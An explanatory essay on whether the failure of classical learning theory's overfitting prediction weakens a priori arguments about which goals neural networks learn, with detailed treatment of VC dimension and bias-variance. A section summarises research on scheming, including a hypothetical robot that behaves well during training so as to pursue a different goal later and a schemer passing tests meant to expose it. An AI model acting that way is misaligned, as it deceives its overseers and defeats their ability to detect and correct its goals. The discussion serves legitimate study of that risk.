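# Classical learning theory's failed overfitting prediction and a priori arguments about what goals neural networks learn

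## The argument from precedent and the ideas it uses

Classical learning theory is a body of mathematics, dating largely from the 1970s onward, about when a program that does well on the examples it learned from will also do well on new ones. Many people read it as a warning that neural networks, the kind of program behind present AI systems, would memorize their examples and do badly on everything else if they had more adjustable numbers than examples. Engineers built such networks anyway, and they mostly did well on new examples. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) see this as a precedent. Much of the worry about advanced AI rests on arguments, mostly from general reasoning, about which goals training will produce. These writers argue that if general reasoning was wrong about how networks would perform on new examples, it may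 also be wrong about which goals they will learn.

Set out in steps, this argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. Classical learning theory predicted that overparameterized neural networks, meaning those with more adjustable numbers than they need to fit their training examples exactly, would overfit: they would fit those examples well and do much worse on new examples from the same source.
2. Mostly they did not.
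3. The prediction failed because it rested on what a network can represent, not on what training selects.
4. Present a priori claims about the goals that networks learn rest on the same kind of reasoning.

So confidence in those claims should fall.

An a priori claim here is a claim about what training will produce that rests on mathematics or general considerations rather than on observation of the relevant kind of trained network. Belrose and Pope (2024) made the comparison with overfitting at length in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Machine-learning researchers largely agree on the history in premises 1 and 2, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports it in a single sentence, as conventional wisdom that practice contradicted. How far the mathematics itself supported that expectation is a separate question. Premises 3 and 4, which apply the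 lesson to goals, are much more open to dispute.

### A network that labels photographs

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with one of ten labels: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses it to introduce the basic concepts of the theory. A classifier is a function that takes a photograph's pixel values and returns a label. The aim is to find a classifier that correctly labels photographs that were not used to make it.

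A neural network is a classifier with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. It takes in pixel values, multiplies and combines them through several layers of arithmetic, and outputs a label. Changing the parameters produces a different classifier, and training is the search for good parameter values. The parameters start at random values, so the first labels are guesses. The training program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error on the training photographs, and shifts them all a little in the direction that reduces it. This method is called gradient descent. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of photographs, which makes it stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and a training run takes a great many steps.

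Two kinds of error matter for a classifier $h$:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{training photographs that } h \text{ labels wrongly}}{\text{all training photographs}}, \qquad L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,h(x)\neq y\,]$$

$L_S$ is the training error, which researchers can compute directly. $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the probability of a wrong label on a new photograph $x$, with true label $y$, from the same source $\mathcal{D}$ as the training photographs. Researchers can't compute $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ exactly because they don't have the whole source, so they keep some photographs out of training and measure the error on those, which is called the test error. The generalization gap is the error on new examples minus the training error, $L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) - L_S(h)$, and a network generalizes well when the gap is small. This set-up assumes that new examples come from the same source as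 the training examples.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, more than 27 for every photograph in the collection. It labelled all the training photographs correctly and scored 85.75% on the test photographs without two common aids to generalization (altered copies of the photographs and a penalty on large parameters). With both aids, it scored 89.05%. The researchers then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same kind of network again. It matched every training label but scored 9.78% on the test photographs, about what guessing among ten labels would give. This is pure overfitting, with no training error and a generalization gap of about 90 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the network trained on true labels.

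Both runs used the same architecture (the fixed layout of layers and connections), so both classifiers belong to the same hypothesis class, the set of all functions the network can represent by some setting of its parameters. This class depends only on the architecture, so a theorist can study it before training. Classical theory measures the richness of such a class, most famously by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

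The run with random labels is also direct evidence that the network was overparameterized, because a network that can fit meaningless labels has spare capacity. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples, where each example consists of $d$ numbers. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), so the formula gives 123,072 parameters for the entire collection. The network in the experiment had a different design, but it had thirteen times that many.

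The hypothesis class contains a classifier that labels new photographs well, but also an enormous number of others that fit the training photographs equally well and fail on everything else. Training on the true labels returned one of the good ones. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others. *What are Inductive Biases?* (AISafety.info, 2024) gives the example of someone who records how energetic they feel at various times over a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict the future. The method works tolerably between the points, but beyond them it predicts energy that rises or falls forever. No amount of data will make it predict a daily cycle, because straight-line extension is built into the method.

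In a neural network the bias has more than one source. The architecture rules out some functions and makes others easy or hard to reach. Gradient descent adds further bias. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, it may only ever reach part of the hypothesis class, which would make the effective class smaller than the nominal one. The same experiments show the effect of architecture. A plainer network with 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than the one above, also fitted every training photograph but got only 52.39% of the test photographs right. That network did overfit by the definition in premise 1, which is partly why premise 2 includes the word "mostly". The comparison is also a small piece of evidence for premise 3, because parameter counts could not have predicted which network would do better on new photographs. The two had about the same number of parameters and the same perfect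 training score, but the plainer one made more than three times as many mistakes on the test photographs.

### From labels to goals

Many AI systems take actions as well as label data. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process gives each stretch of behaviour a number, called the reward, and gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. This makes some actions more likely but doesn't directly put a goal into the network, so it remains an open question which goal, if any, the trained network has.

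The learned objective of a trained system is the goal that best accounts for its behaviour, including its behaviour in conditions unlike its training. The definition includes those conditions because behaviour in training seldom singles out one goal. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a study of AI deception, imagines a system that earns reward for collecting gold coins in an environment where coins are the only gold things. A system that pursues gold coins, one that pursues any gold object, and one that pursues reward and collects coins to get it would all do equally well there, and could not be distinguished by their training records. If gold cupcakes were then placed within easier reach than the coins, the system that pursues any gold object would go for the cupcakes, while the one that pursues gold coins would keep collecting coins.

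Researchers disagree about what such a goal is. Belrose and Pope hold that describing a system as having a goal is only a way of classifying patterns in its behaviour. Carlsmith assumes that the systems in question make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and he treats which goal those plans serve as a real question. The behavioural definition of a learned objective is compatible with both views.

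Most of the argument concerns scheming. A system schemes when it behaves well in training as a means to some other goal that it would pursue later. Carlsmith uses a narrower definition, in which a schemer seeks reward in training specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He lists three requirements. The system must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, it must care about what happens after the period in which its behaviour is scored, and it must judge that earning reward now is a good way to get power for its purposes. He takes a simple hypothetical case from Hubinger and colleagues, in which a robot wants to reach place B but its trainers reward it for reaching place A. Gradient descent will alter the robot if it heads for B during training, so it goes to A until training is over and then goes to B. The system that grabs the gold cupcakes has also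 learned the wrong goal, but it is not scheming, since it hides nothing and will lose reward the first time cupcakes appear in training.

People argue about scheming a priori because a competent schemer would behave well on the tests meant to expose it, which makes a good test result weaker evidence against scheming than one would like. Carlsmith rates theoretical arguments about scheming as only somewhat useful. He wants experiments wherever possible, but he expects that people will have to make some decisions before the evidence is available.

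Two kinds of a priori argument recur. A counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because a great many different goals would lead a system to scheme and so to earn high reward, whereas only a few goals earn high reward without scheming. A simplicity argument is that training favours whatever has the shortest or simplest specification, and that a schemer can have a very simple goal because almost any goal will do, while an honest system needs the particular, perhaps complicated, goal its trainers had in mind.

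In the photograph example, many functions fit the training labels, and most of them are useless on new photographs. Similarly, in the counting argument, many goals fit the training rewards, and most of them are unwanted. Premise 4 is based on this resemblance. Some a priori arguments do more than count, however. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an earlier talk on the same danger, Hubinger (2022) admits that the inductive biases of machine learning are poorly understood, then works through two different accounts of what they might be. Such an argument includes an attempt to work out what training selects, even if the attempt may be a bad one.

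### What the precedent might show

"Confidence should fall" can mean that the a priori arguments deserve no weight, that they deserve some weight but less than their proponents give them, or that their conclusions are false and training will not produce schemers.

Belrose and Pope draw the first of these in their title. Belrose later defended the wording in an online discussion, saying that "no evidence" can fairly describe a negligible amount, so the claim is that the arguments provide almost no evidence. The middle position appears in *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In replies to readers, its author accepts that counting arguments give some evidence, though less the further they are from how people actually train these systems, and notes that this may depart from Belrose and Pope. The post bases this position on an older puzzle about probability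 rather than on the overfitting story. In that puzzle, the chance of an outcome depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

Belrose and Pope also reach the third conclusion, or come very close to it. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith's estimate is about 25%, though for a narrower case. He considers a planning system that is aware of its situation, somewhat more capable than a human, and trained with roughly the methods of 2023. This difference in definitions is unlikely to account for a factor of 250.

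Refuting an argument for scheming does not by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1%. It only returns the probability to whatever the prior and the remaining evidence support. A probability that low requires either a reason to think scheming very improbable from the start or positive evidence that training works against it. Belrose and Pope offer some of each. They regard scheming as a hypothesis with little to recommend it once the counting argument is gone, and they cite separate findings about inductive bias, including that neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only gradually as the input changes. The weight of those findings does not depend on the failed prediction about overfitting.

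Belrose and Pope take the success of large networks on new data as a sign that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalizing the way people want. If that bias covers goals as well as labels, the overfitting record is evidence against scheming itself, not just against one argument for it. But the 85.75% in the photograph experiment is a score on pictures from the same source as the training set, and a schemer would by definition do well on those too.

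## What VC dimension and the bias-variance trade-off say

According to Premise 1 of the argument from precedent, classical learning theory predicted overfitting. This claim rests on a bound on the generalization gap, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed from the late 1960s onward, and on a formula from statistics that splits a learner's error into bias and variance. Nobody disputes the bound or the formula, but it is an open question whether a prediction of overfitting follows from them.

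Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound addresses the possibility that a classifier fits its training data by luck. A classifier that guesses between two labels gets 20 photographs in a row right about once in a million attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for a perfect score if only one classifier was tested. But if a million guessing classifiers were tested, about one should get a perfect score. Training searches through a huge number of classifiers for one with a low training error, and the more classifiers it searches, the weaker the evidence that a low training error provides that the chosen one will work on new data. In *Lecture 6*, the slides for a class in an MIT deep learning course, Isola (2024) uses the term "false positive" for a classifier that fits the training data but fails on new data. Searching more classifiers turns up more false positives, and training on more examples rules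 more of them out.

For a class of $N$ classifiers this worry has a price. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after $n$ training examples, no classifier in the class has a generalization gap above

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Even with a million candidate classifiers, the gap is at most 0.013 given 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$. But a neural network's parameters vary continuously, so the number of candidates, $N$, is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the different ways the functions can label a finite set of inputs.

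### Shattering

With two possible labels, there are $2^m$ ways to label $m$ inputs. A hypothesis class shatters those inputs if it contains, for each labelling, a function that produces that labelling (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*). The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest.

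For example, a straight line on a sheet of paper can classify points by giving one label to those on one side and the other label to those on the other side. Three dots at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labellings, and lines shatter the dots because some line produces each labelling. In two of the labellings, all three dots are on the same side of the line, and in the other six, the line separates one dot from the other two.

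No arrangement of four dots works. If one dot lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the four dots are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three of the dots lie in a row, no line can separate the middle one from the outer two. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore three. The definition requires only one set of three dots that works, so it doesn't matter that three dots in a row don't.

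As the number of inputs grows past a class's VC dimension, the share of possible labellings the class can produce shrinks quickly. If no three dots are in a row, lines can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four dots, but only 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten. In general, a class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(em/d)^d$ labellings of $m$ inputs once $m$ is at least $d$, where $e$ is about 2.718. This bound grows as a power of $m$, while the number of possible labellings, $2^m$, grows exponentially. When a class can produce only a tiny share of the possible labellings, a perfect fit to the real one is unlikely to be luck.

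A linear classifier that takes in $k$ numbers multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks a label according to the sign of the total. It has $k+1$ parameters, and its VC dimension is also $k+1$. But the number of parameters is not a reliable measure of a class's richness, because a class with one parameter can have infinite VC dimension. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) gives an example, which it credits to Levin and Denker. Label a number $x$ positive if $\sin(\alpha x)$ is above zero and negative otherwise, so that $\alpha$ is the only parameter. To label the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 as negative, positive, negative, set $\alpha = 1011\pi$. The digits before the final 1 are the labels in reverse order, with 1 for negative and 0 for positive. The same method produces any labeling of a longer list of such inputs, using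 one more digit for each, so the VC dimension is infinite. Burges also shows that the class still can't shatter every set of inputs, such as four evenly spaced ones.

### Vapnik's bound and two worked cases

In the form that Burges gives, the bound is as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every function $h$ in a class of VC dimension $d$ satisfies

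$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \;\le\; L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln\frac{2n}{d}+1\right)+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}.$$

The term with $d$ is the logarithm of $(2en/d)^d$, an upper bound on the number of ways the class can label $2n$ inputs. It replaces the $\ln N$ in the bound for a finite class. The proof uses $2n$ inputs because it compares the training set with a second, imaginary set of the same size. The other term, $\ln(4/\delta)$, grows with the confidence we require.

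The bound holds for any data source, as long as the training examples and new examples are drawn independently from it. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, stresses that the bound holds for all functions in the class at the same time. It therefore holds for whichever function training returns, so a theorist can apply it without knowing anything about the training method. The bound is useful because it is so general, but its generality also makes it loose.

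Suppose we want to sort photographs into animals and vehicles, with 50,000 training examples (the size of CIFAR-10's standard training set) and $\delta = 0.05$. A linear classifier that uses 100 measurements of each photograph has $d = 101$. Then $2n/d$ is about 990 and its logarithm is about 6.90, so the numerator is $101 \times 7.90 + 4.38$, or about 802. Dividing by 50,000 and taking the square root gives 0.127. If this classifier gets 5% of the training photographs wrong, then with 95% confidence it gets at most about 18% of new ones wrong.

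| VC dimension | Example | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | linear classifier on 100 measurements | 0.127 |
| 3,073 | linear classifier on all 3,072 pixel values | 0.525 |
| 18,700 | | 1.00 |
| 50,000 | network able to fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs | 1.30 |

For a linear classifier on raw pixels the guarantee is already worse than a coin toss. At about 18,700 the bound reaches 1, which nobody needed a theorem for, since no error rate exceeds 100%. Burges reports the same threshold as a ratio: with 10,000 examples, the bound passes 1 once the VC dimension exceeds about 0.37 of the number of examples. When the VC dimension equals the number of examples, the bound is that the gap is at most 130 percentage points. A bound like this is vacuous, because it excludes nothing. (The formula is meant for classes whose VC dimension is below the number of examples. Put in a much larger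 $d$ and the number under the root turns negative, which has no meaning.)

### How large the VC dimension of a network is

Zhang and colleagues constructed a kind of two-layer network that belongs in the bottom row of the table. It needs only 103,072 parameters, a small number for a neural network, to fit any labelling of 50,000 photographs.

Bartlett and colleagues worked out how the VC dimension grows in general for networks whose units use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Write $d(W,L)$ for the largest VC dimension of any such network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers. Then there are constants $c$ and $C$ such that

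$$c\,WL\log(W/L)\;\le\; d(W,L)\;\le\; C\,WL\log W.$$

The VC dimension can be well above the number of parameters, and it grows with depth as well as size. The proof of the lower bound uses a trick much like the one in the sine example. Bartlett and colleagues build a network by hand in which the binary digits of certain weights are the labels. The later layers extract those digits one block at a time, so deeper networks can extract more of them. The construction shows what some setting of the parameters can do, but it involves no training, so it isn't evidence that gradient descent would ever find that setting.

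A useful guarantee would require far more training examples than is practical. If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, a network with a million parameters and ten layers would have a VC dimension of about ten million. Vapnik's formula would then require about 8.4 billion training examples to bring the bound on the gap between training and test error down to 0.1.

Rademacher complexity is a related measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels on the actual training inputs. It is the score of the best-matching function in the class, averaged over random labellings, where a perfect match scores 1 and guessing scores 0. It gives similar bounds, but if the class can fit nearly any random labelling, the score is close to 1, so these bounds are vacuous too.

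By the mid-1990s, theorists knew that VC dimension leaves out a good deal, and they had reasons not to predict a network's performance from its size. Vapnik shows that a linear classifier required to keep a wide margin between its boundary and the examples can have a VC dimension much lower than its number of parameters. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, describes a 1996 result by Peter Bartlett on networks with a fixed architecture. Their VC dimension is also fixed, but how well they generalize varies with the sizes of their weights.

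### For every learner, some distribution defeats it

A vacuous bound would be a stronger warning if a matching theorem showed that learning must fail when the VC dimension is large. Such theorems exist, and their core argument is short.

Suppose a class shatters some set of $2n$ inputs, and a learner receives $n$ examples whose inputs are drawn at random from that set. The learner sees at most half of the set. If coin tosses decide all $2n$ labels, the labels in the training examples carry no information about the others, so on inputs it hasn't seen, the learner is wrong half the time on average. Those inputs make up at least half of the set, so its average error is at least $\tfrac14$. At least one labelling must give an error as high as this average, and because the class shatters the set, it contains a function that gets that labelling entirely right.

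So for any learner there is a task that some function in the class performs perfectly but on which the learner's expected error is at least 25%. If the class contains all possible functions on an unlimited supply of inputs, no number of examples is enough, because the same argument works for every $n$. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude from it that every learning algorithm must have an inductive bias.

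Set side by side, the guarantee for a small VC dimension and the negative result for a large one are

$$\text{for every } \mathcal{D}:\quad \Pr_S\big[\,\text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},\;\; L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)-L_S(h)\le \varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

$$\text{for every learner } A \text{ there is a } \mathcal{D}:\quad \mathbb{E}_S\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(A(S))\big]\ge \tfrac14$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the hypothesis class, $\varepsilon$ is the size of gap one is willing to accept, and $A(S)$ is the function that learner $A$ returns from training set $S$. The order of the words in the negative result matters a great deal. The learner comes first, and the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ comes second, made to measure for that learner. The reverse order, with one distribution that defeats every learner, would be false here. For any of these tasks there is a learner that ignores its examples, always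 returns the right function, and never makes a mistake.

A forecast about CIFAR-10, by contrast, concerns one learner (gradient descent on a particular network) and one distribution (the source of those photographs). The negative result implies that some distribution defeats that learner, but it gives no reason to think the photographs come from that distribution. The proof suggests they don't, because its hard cases assign labels by coin toss, so the label of one input is no guide to the label of any other. The labels of similar photographs are related, since shifting a picture of a horse by one pixel almost never changes its label. Text also has regularities, since the words so far make some next words far more likely than others. Finding out whether a given network picks up these regularities requires studying networks and data.

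Vapnik writes that an analysis of learning by minimizing training error "must be a worst case analysis". He also shows that a finite VC dimension is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that this kind of learning is reliable for every distribution. Learning can still succeed on a particular distribution without a finite VC dimension.

The theory also considers the worst function in the class, and this second worst case would remain even if one fixed the distribution. Vapnik gives a version of the condition for a single known distribution, based on how many labellings the class can produce on typical samples from it. Networks that fit random labels on real photographs do badly by that measure too. If the condition fails for photographs, then for typical training sets some setting of the parameters has a training error far from its error on new photographs. Zhang and colleagues' network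 had such settings, but when they trained it on the true labels, gradient descent returned a setting without that large gap.

### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The formula from statistics applies most directly to predicting numbers. Suppose the quantity to predict is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true relationship and $\varepsilon$ is now random noise with average zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A learner gets a random training set and returns a prediction function $\hat h$. A different training set would have led to a different $\hat h$. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, set the following as an exercise. At any input $x$,

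$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat h(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(f(x)-\mathbb{E}\hat h(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat h(x)-\mathbb{E}\hat h(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

where the averages run over training sets and over the noise in $y$. Bias is how far the learner's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions jump around from one training set to another.

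Suppose the true value at some input is 10 and the noise has variance 4. Half of all training sets lead the learner to predict 8, and half lead it to predict 14. Its average prediction is 11, so the squared bias is 1. Each prediction is 3 away from that average, so the variance is 9. The expected squared error is $1 + 9 + 4 = 14$. Computing the error directly gives the same total, since the squared distances from the truth are 4 and 16, which average 10, and the noise adds 4.

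The formula follows from writing $y-\hat h(x)$ as the sum of three parts, $f(x)-\mathbb{E}\hat h(x)$, $\mathbb{E}\hat h(x)-\hat h(x)$ and $\varepsilon$, then squaring the sum and averaging. The averages of the three squares are the three terms of the formula. The cross terms average to zero because the second and third parts each have an average of zero and the noise in a new example is independent of the training set.

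The U-shaped error curve comes from adding a claim about how bias and variance change as models grow. A very small model can't fit the true relationship, so its bias is high. As it gains parameters, its bias falls, but it begins to fit the noise in its particular training set, so its variance rises. Total error therefore falls and then rises. Lafon and Thomas describe the common conclusion as being that larger models are worse beyond a certain threshold.

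In a well-known illustration from the first chapter of his 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, Christopher Bishop takes ten evenly spaced points from a sine curve, adds a little noise to each, and fits polynomials of increasing order. A straight line misses the shape, and a third-order polynomial follows it well. A ninth-order polynomial has ten coefficients, enough to pass through all ten points exactly, but it swings wildly between them. In a similar sequence in Isola's slides, the most suitable curve has a complexity setting of 3, and a curve with a setting of 20 swings far off to reach the noisy points.

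Each prediction of the ninth-order polynomial is a weighted sum of the ten observed values, and the curve swings widely near the ends of the range because some of the weights there are large. Halfway between the first two points, the variance of the prediction is about 38 times the variance of the noise, compared with about 0.3 times for a straight line at the same place. In the middle of the range, the polynomial's variance is only about 0.8 times that of the noise. This is overfitting in the sense of premise 1, and anyone who learned the subject from such examples had good reason to expect it from large models.

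In the same chapter, however, Bishop writes that from a Bayesian point of view, a model can have far more parameters than data points without difficulty. A Bayesian method averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data, instead of picking the one that fits best. Bishop adds that the effective number of parameters in such a model adjusts to the amount of data. He also shows that penalizing large coefficients removes most of the swings in the ninth-order polynomial, even though it still has ten coefficients and there are still ten points.

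The formula for bias and variance is an identity that holds for every learner, including one whose variance falls as it grows, and it does not contain the number of parameters. The claim that variance rises with the number of parameters is separate, and whether it holds depends on the learner. Ordinary least squares picks the $p$ coefficients that minimize squared error on $n$ points. When $p$ is no larger than $n$, one can prove that its variance, averaged over the training inputs, is $\sigma^2 p/n$, which rises with $p$. Once $p$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many settings of the coefficients fit the points exactly, so minimizing squared error no longer picks out one function, and the variance depends on which one the method returns.

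It is easy to construct learners for which the claim is false. One that ignores its data and always predicts 7 has a variance of zero, no matter how many unused parameters it has. Isola offers a less trivial case, a predictor

$$h(x) = 10^{-100} f(x) + (1-10^{-100})\,g(x).$$

Suppose a model $h$ is built from two component models, $f$ with a billion parameters and $g$ with three, so that $h$ has a billion and three. Unless the outputs of $f$ are extremely large, $h$ behaves just like $g$ and has the variance of a three-parameter model. Isola asks how many parameters $h$ has, and whether it matters.

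Some versions of the U-shaped curve use VC theory in place of variance, and they need a similar addition. Lafon and Thomas split a learner's excess error into approximation error (how far the best function in the class is from the best possible) and estimation error (how far the learner's choice is from the best function in the class). They prove that, for a learner that minimizes training error, the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training error and expected error for any function in the class. As the class grows, this upper bound rises, but the estimation error may either rise or stay the same.

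### From "no guarantee" to "it will overfit"

A VC dimension that is small compared with the number of examples guarantees a small generalization gap, but a large VC dimension doesn't imply a large gap. People who expected large networks to overfit often inferred that it did. Similarly, a certificate that a bridge can hold ten tonnes is no evidence about whether it can hold twelve. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that a simple class is necessary for a guarantee of good generalization, but that good generalization can happen without a guarantee, and that a complex class may suit a restricted range of distributions very well.

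In 1998 Burges described two classifiers that memorize their training examples. His "notebook classifier" writes down the labels of as many training examples as its notebook has room for, and gives every other input the same label. With room for all $n$ examples, it has a VC dimension of $n$ and no training error, but it gets half of all new examples wrong if the two labels are equally common. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new input the label of the closest training example. It also has no training error, and its VC dimension is infinite. Judged by the bound, it is the worse of the two, but it often performs well. Burges concluded that "infinite 'capacity' does not guarantee poor performance". He also noted that, of two machines with equal training error, the one with the higher VC dimension may perform better.

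People still sometimes treat the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on LessWrong, says that if the VC results for neural networks are roughly tight, then no network with even 100,000 parameters should do anything useful on data outside its training set. But "tight" can apply to two different results. Bartlett and colleagues' estimate of the VC dimension is nearly tight, which means that some networks really do have a VC dimension that large. Vapnik's bound on the gap is fairly tight for the worst distributions. Together, these results imply only that a large network would fail on some distribution, and it could still do very well on photographs.

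Two further assumptions would make the forecast valid. The first is that nearly all the functions in the class that fit the training examples do badly on new examples. The second is that training picks among the functions that fit as if at random. Isola's slides list the second assumption beside a diagram of the classical picture.

With both in place, the prediction of overfitting is very strong. Suppose a network can give 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs any labels, again with two possible labels. If the training labels are fixed at their correct values, all $2^{10{,}000}$ labellings of the test photographs are still available, and fewer than one in $10^{86}$ of them has an error below 40%. A learner that picked one of these labellings at random would be practically certain to overfit.

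The assumption about nearly all functions follows from counting, at least if one counts labellings of the test photographs in this way. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the assumption about random choice, which concerns how gradient descent behaves. Neither VC dimension nor the bias-variance formula gives evidence for or against that assumption. The hypothesis class, and so its VC dimension, is the same whichever method chooses the function, and the formula describes the error of any method without predicting what that error will be.

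## Who predicted overfitting, and what experiments showed

In the 1980s and 1990s, learning theorists mostly published proofs of guarantees and worst-case results. The outright predictions of overfitting, which Premise 1 attributes to classical learning theory, came from statisticians, textbooks and practical guides. During the same period, some researchers who trained oversized networks reported that they did not see the overfitting they had expected.

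### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory to the question of how many training examples a network needs. They considered networks of threshold units, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Suppose such a network has $W$ weights and $N$ units, and we want an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on new examples. Baum and Haussler proved that

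$$m \;\ge\; \frac{32\,W}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{32\,N}{\varepsilon}$$

random training examples are enough. If training finds weights that get all but a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of those examples right, the network will almost certainly get all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new examples right. Like Vapnik's bound, this is a guarantee.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed by networks with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output). For any training method that uses fewer than about $W/\varepsilon$ examples, there are data sources on which it has at least a small fixed chance of missing the target error rate, even though some setting of the weights would make no errors there. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how networks will do on photographs or speech.

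Baum and Haussler also gave an estimate that went beyond their theorems. Without the constant and the logarithm, the number of examples is about $W/\varepsilon$, so for 90% accuracy they wrote that one might guess at a need for "about 10 times as many training examples as we have weights". Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of neural networks, had already suggested this rule of thumb, and they thought it worked fairly well in practice.

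The guess asks for far less data than the guarantee. For a network with 10,000 weights and 100 units, the theorem requires about 33 million examples and the rule of thumb 100,000. Even so, the rule did badly once networks grew. For the 1.6-million-parameter network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, it would call for 16.5 million photographs, and that network did well with 50,000. (It used a different kind of unit and chose among ten labels instead of two, but neither difference is likely to explain a factor of 330.)

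Baum and Haussler also showed that when a training method sets many weights to zero, the number of examples needed depends mainly on how many weights are left, and grows only logarithmically with the size of the original network. So their 1989 paper already allowed for a large network that needs few examples because training uses only part of it. Premise 3 is right that the rule of thumb counted what a network has available, but the rule's originators knew that the training method could matter.

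### Warnings from statistics

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) gave the best-known version of the statistical warning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They wrote that a network with very few hidden units will have high bias, while one with a great many can fit its training data exactly, but with "the danger of a significant variance contribution" to its error. They added that stopping training before it fully converges might reduce this danger.

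Their own experiments only partly support the warning. In one, a network learned from 100 labelled points whether a point lay above or below a wavy line. With clean labels, a network with 15 hidden units, the largest they tried, did best. When they blurred the boundary so that points near it could get either label, a single hidden unit did best. This matches the classical trade-off, in which noise favours smaller networks. But none of these networks had more weights than examples, since even the largest, with two inputs and 15 hidden units, had only 61 weights.

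In the other experiment, Geman and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits from 200 examples, with a fifth of the pixels flipped at random. The largest network had 24 hidden units and about 6,400 weights. Bias fell and variance mostly rose as the networks grew, but the variance dipped again among the largest ones. Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to complications in training, including their stopping each run at its best point. It looks a little like the double descent that later experiments found, but one can't be sure because of the early stopping.

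They concluded that current networks were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", because a learner flexible enough for such problems would need prohibitively large training sets. Their remedy was to build carefully designed biases into the architecture. Part of this forecast has held up well. Convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, have such a bias because they apply the same small filters all over a picture, and in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues they did far better than plain networks. However, those same convolutional networks could memorize random labels, and the argument from variance gives no reason to expect good results from a network with that much freedom.

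Textbooks made the forecast in more general terms. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard text by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, warns that a model with no training error has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly". It also advises that too many hidden units are better than too few, as long as a penalty shrinks the surplus weights. So Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman expected poor generalization from an exact fit more than from a network's size. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) describes the U-shaped curve of error against complexity as omnipresent in introductions to the subject.

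Warren Sarle, a statistician, maintained a list of frequently asked questions for working programmers on an internet newsgroup about neural networks. In the 2001 revision of *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7*, Sarle (1997) says that one is unlikely to see much overfitting with at least 30 training cases per weight, and that 5 may be enough if the data contain no noise. He calls such rules crude approximations at best. He also predicts that, with conventional optimization algorithms, a network with more weights than training cases "is likely to overfit", so there is little point in trying one.

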